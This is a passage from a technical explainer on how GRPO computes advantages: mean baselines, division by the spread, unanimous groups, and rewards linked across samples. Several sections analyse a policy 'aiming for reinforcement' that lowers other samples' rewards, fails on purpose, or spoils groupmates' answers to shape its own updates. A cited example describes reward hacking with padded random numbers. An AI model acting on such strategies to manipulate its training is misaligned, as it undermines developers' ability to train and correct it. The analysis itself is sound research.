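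*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of divisors, part of a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 48 prompts per batch and 16 answers per prompt. They always subtracted the group mean, then divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the batch's, or did not divide at all. All three methods did about equally well, and the researchers adopted the batch version because it was marginally better and had a sounder theoretical basis. *Magistral* likewise reports no significant difference between minibatch, group and no normalization. These experiments varied only the divisor, so they don't show which mean to subtract.

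### Where the two aims part

On a fixed prompt, group centring works like the fixed baseline of 0.4 in the earlier examples, and changes neither the preferred answer nor the attitude to risk. If the other samples' rewards stay the same, raising an answer's reward by 0.1 in a group of four raises its advantage by 0.075, whether the group is doing well or badly. Batch whitening adds a division, but one sample hardly affects the standard deviation of a large batch. (Dividing by the standard deviation of a small group is a different matter.)

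Subtracting the average also doesn't change how a policy should divide its effort among prompts it must answer. Raising the success rate by five percentage points adds the same amount to the expected advantage on every prompt, just as it does to the expected reward.

Aiming for reward and aiming for reinforcement can lead to different choices when the policy picks which prompt to attempt. Suppose a training setup offers two problems. The policy usually solves the easy one 95% of the time and the harder one 50% of the time, and on this occasion extra care would raise these chances to 100% and 70%. A reward-aiming policy picks the easy problem because its expected reward is 1 rather than 0.7. If the baseline is the policy's usual success rate on the chosen problem, the expected advantage is 0.05 for the easy problem and 0.20 for the harder one, so a reinforcement-aiming policy picks the harder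 one.

This depends on the baseline changing with the choice of problem. If the baseline is a batch mean of 0.6 for both problems, the expected advantages are 0.4 and 0.1, and both policies pick the easy one. The policies also agree if the choice is part of the answer, because all the samples then belong to one group and share a baseline, even when they attempt different problems.

Aiming for reward and aiming for reinforcement can also favor different actions if the policy can affect the rewards it is compared with. In the easy group above, the answer that scored 0.90 had an advantage of −0.0375. If the policy, while writing that answer, could lower the other three rewards from 0.95 to 0.50, the group mean would fall to 0.60 and the answer's advantage would rise to +0.30. The answer's own reward would still be 0.90, so a policy aiming for reward would gain nothing by lowering the others.

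## Dividing by the spread and which successes are reinforced most

The original form of GRPO divides each centred reward by the group's standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1, the weight of a correct answer then depends only on the group's size and how many of its answers are correct.

### One reward, many weights

Suppose k of the G answers in a group are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean reward is k/G, so each correct answer lies (G − k)/G above it and each wrong answer lies k/G below it. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

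σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Dividing the two distances by σ gives the advantages:

correct answer: +√((G − k)/k)

wrong answer: −√(k/(G − k))

The table shows the results for groups of eight.

| Correct answers in the group | σ | Correct answer, mean subtracted only | Correct answer, after division | Wrong answer, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
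| 7 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 in every row, but it weighs seven times as much when it is the group's only success as when it is one of seven. Subtracting the mean already produces this sevenfold range, because 0.875 is seven times 0.125. Dividing by the spread gives answers in lopsided groups more weight relative to those in evenly split ones. It raises the weight of a lone success from 1.75 to 2.65 times that of a success in an even split. Failures mirror this, so training pushes down hardest on a lone wrong answer among seven correct ones.

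### How far a whole group moves the model

A lone success gets the strongest push of any correct answer, yet an evenly split group has more effect on the model. Bay and Yearick explain this with an identity that holds exactly for right-or-wrong rewards and any mixed group:

update from one prompt = σ × (average gradient of correct answers − average gradient of wrong answers)

The gradients here are those of each answer's log-probability. The identity follows from adding up the weights. Each of the k correct answers has weight √((G − k)/k), so their weights total √(k(G − k)). The wrong answers' weights total −√(k(G − k)). The trainer averages over the G samples, which divides these totals by G and gives σ and −σ.

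In a group of eight, a lone success has a weight of 2.65, which is all of the group's positive weight, so the multiplier σ is 2.65/8 = 0.33. In an even split, the four successes have a weight of 1 each, so σ is 4/8 = 0.5. Without the division, the multiplier would be σ², which is 0.11 for the lone success and 0.25 for the even split. The division therefore raises the lone success's multiplier from 44% to 66% of the even split's, but the even split's is still larger.

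Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, reach the same ordering by adding up the sizes of all the weights in a group. The total is 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. This gives 8 for the even split and 5.3 for the lone success. They conclude that problems of medium difficulty dominate GRPO's updates.

The length of the update depends on both the multiplier and the difference between the two average gradients. An average over four successes varies less than the gradient of a single success. If the gradients were only unrelated noise, this would exactly cancel the effect of σ, because the squared weights add up to G in every mixed group. An even split therefore moves the model further in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, but not necessarily further overall.

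### The goal that replaces average accuracy

The division also replaces average accuracy as the goal of training. With p now standing for the policy's success rate on a prompt, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. The division therefore turns the prompt's average update from ∇p into

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ 2 arcsin(√p)

The equality follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)). *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) describes GRPO as a leave-one-out method applied to this function of the success rate instead of the success rate itself.

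The derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) is 2 at a success rate p of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Suppose an update raises the success rate on one prompt from 5% to 6% and lowers it on another from 50% to 48%. Average accuracy over the two prompts falls by half a percentage point. But 2 arcsin(√p) rises by 0.044 on the first prompt and falls by 0.040 on the second, so GRPO's large-group objective increases.

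Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that the function always increases with p, so a policy that solves every prompt maximizes both objectives, although training may take a different path to it. Statisticians have long used the same function to stabilize variance, which means that the transformed success rate is about equally noisy whatever the true rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this property makes training more stable.

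Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, also derived the arcsine objective and worked out its exact form for finite groups. Implementations usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that a larger constant brings the objective closer to plain accuracy. They note that with a single question, maximizing any increasing function of the success rate is the same problem, so the choice of function matters only when success on one question trades off against success on another. They see no reason to prefer any of these functions over the success rate itself.

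### Difficulty bias and its size

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by the standard deviation and a separate length term. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch does not cause this bias, because every question in the batch has the same divisor.

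In a group split seven to one, dividing by the spread gives the odd answer out a weight of 2.65. The prompt as a whole still has a smaller multiplier than one whose answers split evenly, and it gains only in comparison with training that leaves out the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in post-training, says that a seven-to-one group gets inflated advantages while evenly contested groups get little emphasis. This is true of the odd answer, but it is easy to misread as a claim about the whole prompt.

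Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each, to estimate the effect of dividing by the spread. They computed how the total strength of the updates would be distributed among problems if the groups were very large. The division would raise the share from 13.9% to 24.7% for problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, and lower it from 22.8% to 17.5% for problems solved 40% to 60% of the time.

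At ordinary group sizes, the shift is much smaller. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the extreme prompts' share was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it. When the policy solves a prompt only 5% of the time, most groups of eight contain no correct answer and produce no update. The average update for such a prompt is 54% of what the large-group formula predicts, compared with 93% for a prompt solved half the time. Reaching 95% of the prediction takes 69 samples per group for the harder prompt and 11 for the one solved half the time.

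The simulation had 6,000 artificial prompts, each with one adjustable number that set its success rate, and starting rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started hardest had an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. No two prompts shared a parameter, so the run compared only speeds of learning, and one prompt could not improve at another's expense. If the step sizes were equal, the division also made every update at least twice as large, because σ never exceeds 0.5, and this could explain part of the gap.

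Evidence from language models gives less support to any fixed emphasis on extreme prompts. In Khatri and colleagues' large comparison, the choice of divisor made little difference. Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, rescaling GRPO's advantages to favour either easy or hard problems. They concluded that learning was most efficient when the emphasis moved gradually from easier to harder problems. A formula that treats success rates of 5% and 95% alike cannot produce that shift.

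### The baseline in mixed groups

Another distortion works against hard prompts. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares each advantage with the value it would have if the trainer knew the policy's true success rate. The comparison includes only groups with both successes and failures, since groups whose answers all score the same have no effect. On a hard prompt, the requirement of at least one success tends to push the group's mean above the true success rate.

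If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, a correct answer should ideally have an advantage of 0.95 before the division. In groups of eight that contain both correct and wrong answers, the average is about 0.83. Wrong answers to easy prompts are likewise pushed down less than they should be. With at most eight samples, a correct answer's advantage is always too low on prompts that the policy solves less than an eighth of the time. The division does not correct this, because the trainer computes σ from the same samples. Dividing the ideal advantage by the true standard deviation gives 4.36 for a correct answer to the 5% prompt, but no answer in a group of eight can exceed 2.65.

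Yang and colleagues state that their result holds only for mixed groups and that the errors average to zero over all groups, so subtracting the group mean need not bias training as a whole. Their remedy adjusts the weights with a running estimate of difficulty and improved GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. The gains may come from the greater emphasis on hard prompts, whether or not the bias was harmful.

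### When small differences count as much as large ones

Dividing by the spread discards the scale of the rewards, as whitening over a batch does. Under Mistral's scoring rules, a group of long but correct answers scored 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. The division gives them advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, the same as rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 would give, so an additional length penalty of 0.05 counts as much as a wrong answer. On the hard problem, where the rewards were 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the wrong answer in the right format gets +1.73, the same advantage as a lone correct answer would get.

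With two samples, dividing by the spread keeps only the sign of the reward difference, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show how this affects training that adds several rewards together. Suppose each of two answers can earn one point for correctness and one for format. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (*GDPO* uses G − 1 in the standard deviation; with the formula used above, the advantages would be −1 and +1.) An answer that scores higher than the other on both rewards therefore gets no more weight than one that scores higher on only one.

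GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalizes each reward separately and adds the results. Answers with total rewards of 0 and 2 then get advantages of −1.41 and +1.41, twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1. GDPO also normalizes over the batch to keep the overall scale steady. The advantages still cancel to zero if every answer earns exactly one of two rewards.

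Liu and colleagues tested the methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call software tools, with four samples per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Answers in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
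| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model learned to earn the correctness reward but never the format reward. Removing the division restores average reward as the objective, but it is not a safe default when rewards differ in scale. In another test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Before this training, it scored 29.8% on AIME problems but exceeded the limit on more than nine answers in ten. Both GDPO and GRPO shortened its answers, but its score fell to 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

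### Why random outcomes can favour overconfidence

So far, dividing by the spread has changed how much weight answers get, but it has not made a worse answer to a prompt outrank a better one. It can do so when the reward depends on chance. Suppose a model forecasts rain, and the true chance is 70%. The reward is minus the squared error (the Brier score), so a forecast of 90% scores −(1 − 0.9)² = −0.01 if it rains and −0.81 if it stays dry. The honest forecast, 70%, earns the highest average score. The model forecasts 70% in half of the group's samples and 90% in the other half, and all of them are scored against the same weather.

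| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if dry | Average score | Advantage if it rains | Advantage if dry | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The 90% forecast scores slightly higher than the 70% forecast on rainy days and much lower on dry ones. Dividing by the spread makes these differences the same size, so training reinforces the forecast that scores higher more often, even though its average score is lower. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give average advantages of +0.02 for 70% and −0.02 for 90%, which correctly ranks the 70% forecast higher. If the policy later chooses between 90% and 99%, the division favours 99% for the same reason.

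In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this drift in experiments. They first trained a minimal model to state probabilities for 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Under GRPO, the forecasts went to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. The calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239 under GRPO and 0.002 without the division.

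They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell, using outcomes from a real laboratory dataset. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, the division hardly changed accuracy, measured as the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem.

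Their explanation uses two standard deviations of the scores, one for groups where the answer turns out to be yes and one for groups where it turns out to be no. As the policy's forecasts rise above 50%, scores spread out more when the answer is no. Dividing by the standard deviation then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the gain, which pushes the forecasts higher and widens the difference between the two standard deviations again.

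Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, the update acts as if each outcome's true probability were proportional to

true probability / (standard deviation of the scores under that outcome + a small constant)

In the rain example, the standard deviations are 0.04 for rain and 0.16 for dry weather. Ignoring the constant, dividing each outcome's chance by its standard deviation gives a ratio of 0.7/0.04 to 0.3/0.16, so training proceeds as if the chance of rain were about 90%. The distortion depends on the policy's current forecasts, and with other standard deviations it can flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. In their experiments on forecasting real events, dividing by the standard deviation worsened probability scores but left the accuracy of the top choice largely unchanged, and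 they trained their main system without it.

### Effort, ranking and risk

When rewards are deterministic and the other samples' scores are unchanged, raising a sample's reward never lowers its advantage after dividing by the spread, though that advantage has an upper limit. When each sample's reward is independently random and either 0 or 1, the answer most likely to succeed also has the highest expected advantage. On such a prompt, a policy that aims for reinforcement and one that aims for reward choose the same answer.

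A reward-aiming policy and a reinforcement-aiming policy can divide limited effort differently among prompts. Suppose extra work would raise the chance of success by five percentage points on any prompt, so that expected reward rises by 0.05 wherever the work is done. In a large group, the expected advantage rises by 0.23 on a prompt that the policy usually solves 5% or 95% of the time, but by only 0.10 on one that it solves half the time. A reinforcement-aiming policy would therefore work first on prompts at either extreme. The incentive to do so is much weaker in groups of eight, where the increases are 0.12 and 0.09.

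When all the samples face the same random outcome, aiming for reward and aiming for reinforcement can favor different answers to a single prompt. In the rain example, a policy aiming for reward forecasts 70%, while one aiming for reinforcement forecasts 90%. To choose 90% deliberately, the policy would have to know that training divides by the spread and anticipate the other samples' forecasts. The experimental results do not require such knowledge, since the updates alone can build a habit of overconfidence.

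In small groups, dividing by the spread can also discourage gambles whose outcome affects only one sample. Suppose the other three samples score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A safe answer that scores 0.6 has an advantage of 0.90. A gamble that scores 1 or 0.3 with equal probability has a higher expected reward, 0.65, but its advantage is 1.65 or −1.34, which averages 0.15. This is because a score of 1 widens the group's spread, which reduces its own advantage. A policy aiming for reward would take the gamble, while one aiming for reinforcement would choose the safe answer. If the mean were subtracted without dividing by the spread, both would gamble.

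## Groups in which every answer scores the same

A group is unanimous when all its samples receive the same reward. If a policy answers a problem correctly eight times out of eight, the group's mean reward is 1, so every answer has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations add a small constant to it before dividing by it, which keeps the advantage at zero. The correct answers therefore get no reinforcement from the reward. If all eight answers were wrong, their advantages would also be zero, so they would get no negative reinforcement.

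### How common unanimous groups are

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p and the rewards are 0 or 1. All G samples are correct with probability p^G, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

probability of a unanimous group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a prompt that the policy solves 95% of the time, the chance that every answer in a group scores the same is 66% with groups of eight and 44% with groups of sixteen. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, the chance is below 1% even with groups of eight.

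The policy's average success rate is a poor guide to how many groups will be unanimous. If the policy solves one prompt 5% of the time and another 95% of the time, the average of 50% suggests that unanimous groups of eight are rare, but each prompt produces them 66% of the time. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The average success rate of 32.5% implied that 56% of groups of two would be unanimous, but the measured rate was 90% because the model always failed 57.5% of the problems and always solved another 22.5%.

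Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of problems in the Big-Math collection would give a unanimous group at a group size of eight, and 17% at a group size of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. About 11% of the problems had the same result in all 64 attempts, and they treat these as unanimous at any group size. That probably overstates the share that would always be unanimous, since a policy with a true success rate of 99% on a problem would still solve it 64 times in a row about half the time.

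The share of unanimous groups tends to grow as a model improves, because the policy starts to always solve prompts it used to solve only sometimes, while the hardest prompts may stay unsolved. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run, the share rose toward 100% as the policy mastered its prompts. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured shares of 28% to 45% while training models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. Across 245 runs, the share early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which affect accuracy in other ways, so the correlation does not show how much harm the unanimous groups did.

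A model can still learn when every answer scores the same in a high share of groups. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 32-billion-parameter model for which 70% of training steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma nearly stopped the run, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

### Discarding unanimous groups

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DAPO*. Their full method, Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, also changes GRPO's clipping rule. They trained on batches of 512 prompts with 16 answers each, and dynamic sampling fills a batch as follows:

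1. The software draws prompts, samples 16 answers to each and scores them.
2. It discards every group in which all the answers are correct or all are wrong.
3. It adds the remaining groups to a buffer. If the buffer is not yet full, it draws more prompts and repeats the process.
4. Once the buffer is full, it computes the advantages and updates the model.

If every answer scores the same in 32% of groups, the Big-Math figure for groups of sixteen, the software must try about 753 prompts to fill a batch of 512. Without the filter, the batch would contain about 348 groups with mixed scores and 164 with no effect on the update. Averaging over 512 mixed groups makes the update about 1.5 times as large and less noisy relative to its size. The expected direction does not change, because the discarded groups contributed nothing and each prompt's share of the total stays the same. Answers in a group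 where every score is perfect still get no reinforcement, because the filter removes that group from the batch.

Dynamic sampling raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. It was the last of five changes that together raised accuracy from 30% to 50%, and the experiment did not test it alone. According to *DAPO*, the extra sampling had little effect on total training time because a few very long answers account for most of the generation time and the model needed fewer updates to reach the same accuracy. The method may add more computation in other settings. Bay and Yearick's simulation needed 3.5 times as many samples with it.

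Some recipes also remove prompts that still produce mixed groups. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop any prompt that the policy has solved at least 90% of the time. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on prompts where at least half of the sampled answers are wrong, which worked better than removing only unanimous groups. Under that rule, a correct answer in a group with five correct and three wrong answers gets no reinforcement either.

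Another approach is to produce fewer unanimous groups. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that recently gave mixed results. Accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training but levelled off at the same point. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that drawing more samples per prompt reduced the rate of unanimous groups by 17% for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Giving unanimous groups a weight

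A trainer can instead compare each reward with a fixed number. Nie and colleagues use 2r − 1 as the update weight, so every correct answer gets +1 and every wrong answer gets −1, whatever the rest of the group scored.

On a prompt that the policy always solves, these weights are constant and their pushes cancel on average, as they do under batch centring. If the policy sometimes fails, however, reinforcing an all-correct group makes the wrong answers that it did not sample less likely. Averaged over all groups, the contributions to the update are

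from all-correct groups: p^(G−1) · ∇p

from all-wrong groups: (1 − p)^(G−1) · ∇p

If correct answers score +1 and wrong answers score −1, with no baseline subtracted, all-correct and all-wrong groups both raise the success rate p on average. The average update from all groups together is 2∇p. For a prompt with a 95% success rate and groups of eight, all-correct groups supply about 35% of that update. Subtracting the group mean changes only the baseline, so the expected direction stays the same, but mixed groups then supply the whole update.

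In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the difference was very large with small groups. The model solved 25.5% of the GSM8K test problems before training.

| Group size | Group mean with division by the spread | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

They attribute the gap to the 69% of groups that were unanimous in a logged run with groups of four. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On Big-Math, increasing the group size from four to eight reduces the share of unanimous groups only from 59% to 44%, which would hardly account for a rise from 28.4% to 81.7%. Their formula also gives no average push on prompts the policy never solves, which made up more than half of the training set at the start.

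A method by He and colleagues keeps the group mean but, when every answer in a group scores the same, adds invented rewards before computing it. These rewards have no answers attached, so they affect the model only by changing the weights of the real answers. With one reward added to a group of eight answers, each answer gets a weight of about +0.35 if all are correct and about −0.35 if all are wrong. They report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO.

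Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested a similar idea on about 4,300 mathematics problems that the starting model had solved eight times out of eight. They added k rewards of zero to each all-correct group, which gives every correct answer an advantage of

√( k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)) )

In groups of eight, this rises from 0.33 with one added zero to 0.97 with eight. They compared it with several other ways of creating differences within a group. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3 model.

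| Training on solved problems | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Three zero rewards added | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| A reward model's score added | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Correct solutions given a wrong final answer | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Two of eight solutions written to be wrong | 31.53 | 41.22 |

Adding zeros helped the smaller model, but on the larger one it did worse than GRPO. The larger model scored 36.60 with one added zero and 32.36 with eight, so a larger advantage did not improve performance. Yang and colleagues explain that the added zeros give every correct answer the same weight, without indicating which reasoning is better.

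The best results came from instructing the model to write two of the eight solutions with a subtle misconception. Repeating the comparison with GRPO under three random seeds on the smaller model gave a similar gain, from 29.38 to 32.04. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts the policy partway through a failed solution, where mistakes are more common. Models trained this way recovered better from bad beginnings but were slightly more likely to abandon good ones.

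### Would a policy gain by failing on purpose?

A policy that aims for reinforcement would not raise the total weight of a group of eight answers by getting one wrong on purpose. When all eight succeed, GRPO gives each a weight of zero. With seven successes and one failure, it gives each success +0.38 and the failure −2.65, so the weights still sum to zero.

To strengthen only the sample it is writing, a policy should answer correctly. Whatever the other samples score, a correct answer never gets a negative weight and a wrong answer never gets a positive one. For example, if the other seven answers are correct, a correct answer gets a weight of zero and a wrong one gets −2.65.

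Deliberately failing doesn't help a policy strengthen its disposition to answer correctly. Suppose a policy could always succeed on a prompt but chooses to fail one time in eight, and that this is a single softmax choice. With a step size of 1, an update from a group with seven successes and one failure raises its chance of success from 87.5% to 93.1%, which is still below the 100% it would have had if it never chose to fail. The update also weakens the tendency to fail, which the strategy depends on.

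The obvious way to fail on purpose is to solve the problem and then write down a different answer. Training would then give good reasoning a large negative weight. Yang and colleagues created groups of this kind by replacing final answers, and both models ended up worse than before training. More generally, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* finds that penalizing every token of a wrong answer equally can make correct answers less likely.

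Deliberate failure could still make sense under narrower assumptions. A policy might count the positive weights on its successes and ignore the negative weight on its failure, though it would then be aiming at a number in the training log and not at a lasting change in itself. The failures might also have another source. In Yang and colleagues' best method, the trainer's instruction produces the wrong solutions, so the policy's ordinary answers gain weight even though it has no tendency to fail on its own. A policy that could spoil other samples' answers would have a similar opportunity.

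A policy might also fail deliberately to strengthen a trait other than answering correctly, such as checking its results. If all eight samples are correct and include a check, checking gains no net weight. If one of the eight fails, and only that one skips the check, the seven samples with a check get a total weight of +2.65. This doesn't help on this prompt, where the policy was already checking every time. It helps only if the strengthened habit carries over to prompts where the policy checks less often, and if this outweighs any damage from the failures. The policy would also need to be able to fail at a chosen rate.

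A policy that aims for reward has no reason to consider how the other samples score. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 regardless, so the policy keeps answering correctly after the reward has stopped reinforcing those answers.

### Drift without reinforcement

A policy's behaviour on a prompt can change even when every answer to that prompt has zero advantage. Updates from other prompts alter the same parameters, and a KL penalty can still contribute to the update when all the answers in a group score the same. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) demonstrates the penalty's effect by training on 190 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The KL penalty dominated the updates.

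In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee describes a small run in which a Qwen model was supposed to learn to write shorter answers. Instead, it began filling every answer with random numbers up to the limit of 256 tokens. All the answers then had the same length and the same reward, so every advantage was zero. The model had already moved far from its starting point. The KL penalty pulled it part of the way back, but the model did not start improving again.

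When drift causes wrong answers, the reward can correct it. If the success rate on a mastered prompt slips from 100% to 99%, about 8% of groups of eight will contain both correct and wrong answers, and at 95% about a third will. Training on these groups strongly lowers the probability of the wrong answers, so a policy does not need to fail on purpose to keep a correct habit. The reward does not correct drift in traits it does not measure, such as how clearly an answer explains its steps. These can keep drifting while every answer remains correct.

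## When one sample can affect the scores of the others

When a checker scores each answer separately, one sample cannot change another's reward. A high score still raises the group mean and so lowers the other samples' advantages, but this effect averages out and does not change which answers training favours.

This breaks down when a groupmate's reward depends on what the sample contains, because the baseline then depends on the sampled answer.

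### How scores become linked

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, and some trainers counter this by rewarding variety. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a classifier to decide which answers in a group mean the same thing. An answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it. In one of their examples, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". The other two jokes keep their full quality scores. Each bug joke differs from only two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two thirds of its score, a third less than it would if the other bug joke were different.

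Recent papers still use rewards of this kind. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) counts how many stories in the group share a genre, style or tone. *Creative Priming* (2026) tests two rewards that multiply quality by diversity, and trains with the standard GRPO advantage.

An answer's score also depends on the other answers when a judge compares them. A language model asked for absolute scores often gives good answers nearly the same number, so several methods ask it which answer is better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, hold a knockout tournament among the answers to a prompt and turn the final ranking into rewards, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 41.8% of its comparisons with reference solutions on travel-planning tasks, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with absolute scores from the same judge.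 *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses each image's win rate within its group to train image generators, and *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) pairs answers at random.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also reward answers for beating other answers to the same prompt. They warn that a rising reward curve would not show that the model was improving, because the competing answers change along with it.

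Samples could also affect each other through a shared environment. If several agents worked in the same file system, for example, one could delete a file that another needed.

### What the update credits

Gao and colleagues worked out what GRPO optimizes when scores are linked. They analyse the version that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the spread, and they allow any reward that treats a sample's groupmates alike. On average, the update treats answer y as if its reward were

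own(y) − others(y) / (G − 1)

Here own(y) is the expected reward of a sample that gives answer y, others(y) is the expected total reward of the other samples in its group given that answer, and G is the group size.

The proof averages the leave-one-out advantage over all the groups in which the sample gives answer y. This gives own(y) − others(y)/(G − 1), where the first term comes from the sample's own reward and the second from the average reward of the other G − 1 samples. With ordinary rewards, others(y) is the same for every answer, so it acts as a constant baseline and drops out, but with linked rewards it varies with the answer and stays in the update. GRPO subtracts the whole group's mean instead, which only rescales the result.

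The gradient of the group's average reward would add others(y) in full, because an answer affects that average through its own reward and through its effect on the other answers' rewards. GRPO instead subtracts a fraction of others(y). Gao and colleagues call this a tournament, since each answer is credited with its lead over the others in its group and the leads always sum to zero.

| Weight on the others' reward | Update with this weight | Share of a pairwise diversity bonus that reaches the update |
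|---|---|---|
| +1 | Gradient of the group's average reward | All |
| 0 | REINFORCE with a baseline from outside the group | 1/2 |
| −1/(G − 1) | GRPO and leave-one-out | 0 with two samples, 1/3 with four, 3/7 with eight |

The last column assumes a bonus based on a symmetric measure of how much two answers differ. An answer that stands out then raises the bonuses of the other answers in its group by the same total amount as its own. The full gradient counts the bonus twice, REINFORCE counts it once, and GRPO counts it 1 − 1/(G − 1) times.

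Rankings differ because the rewards in a group always add up to the same total. If an answer in a group of four rises from third place to first, it gains 2/3 and the two answers it passes lose 1/3 each. Adding others(y) in full would cancel the gain and leave nothing to learn from. GRPO multiplies the gain by G/(G − 1), or 1.14 with eight samples. Gao and colleagues consider this harmless when the ranking is the only reward.

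### Two different answers and two copies of one

The loss is easiest to see with two samples per prompt. Suppose the reward is quality × (1 + 2 × distance), where distance is 1 for unrelated answers and 0 for copies.

| Qualities of the two answers | Distance | Rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 | 2.4 and 2.4 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 1 | 2.7 and 2.1 | +0.3 and −0.3 |
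| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 and 0.7 | +0.1 and −0.1 |

Two different good answers get three times the reward that two copies would, but the advantages are zero in both cases. When the answers differ in quality, the bonus only magnifies that difference. Training then pushes the weaker answer down hardest in the most diverse pairs, so a larger bonus can make the policy less varied. Dividing by the spread doesn't help, because with two samples it keeps only the sign of the difference.

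### Crediting a sample with what it adds

The correction, Team-GRPO, compares the group with the same group minus one sample:

advantage = G × (mean reward of the group − mean reward of the group without this sample)

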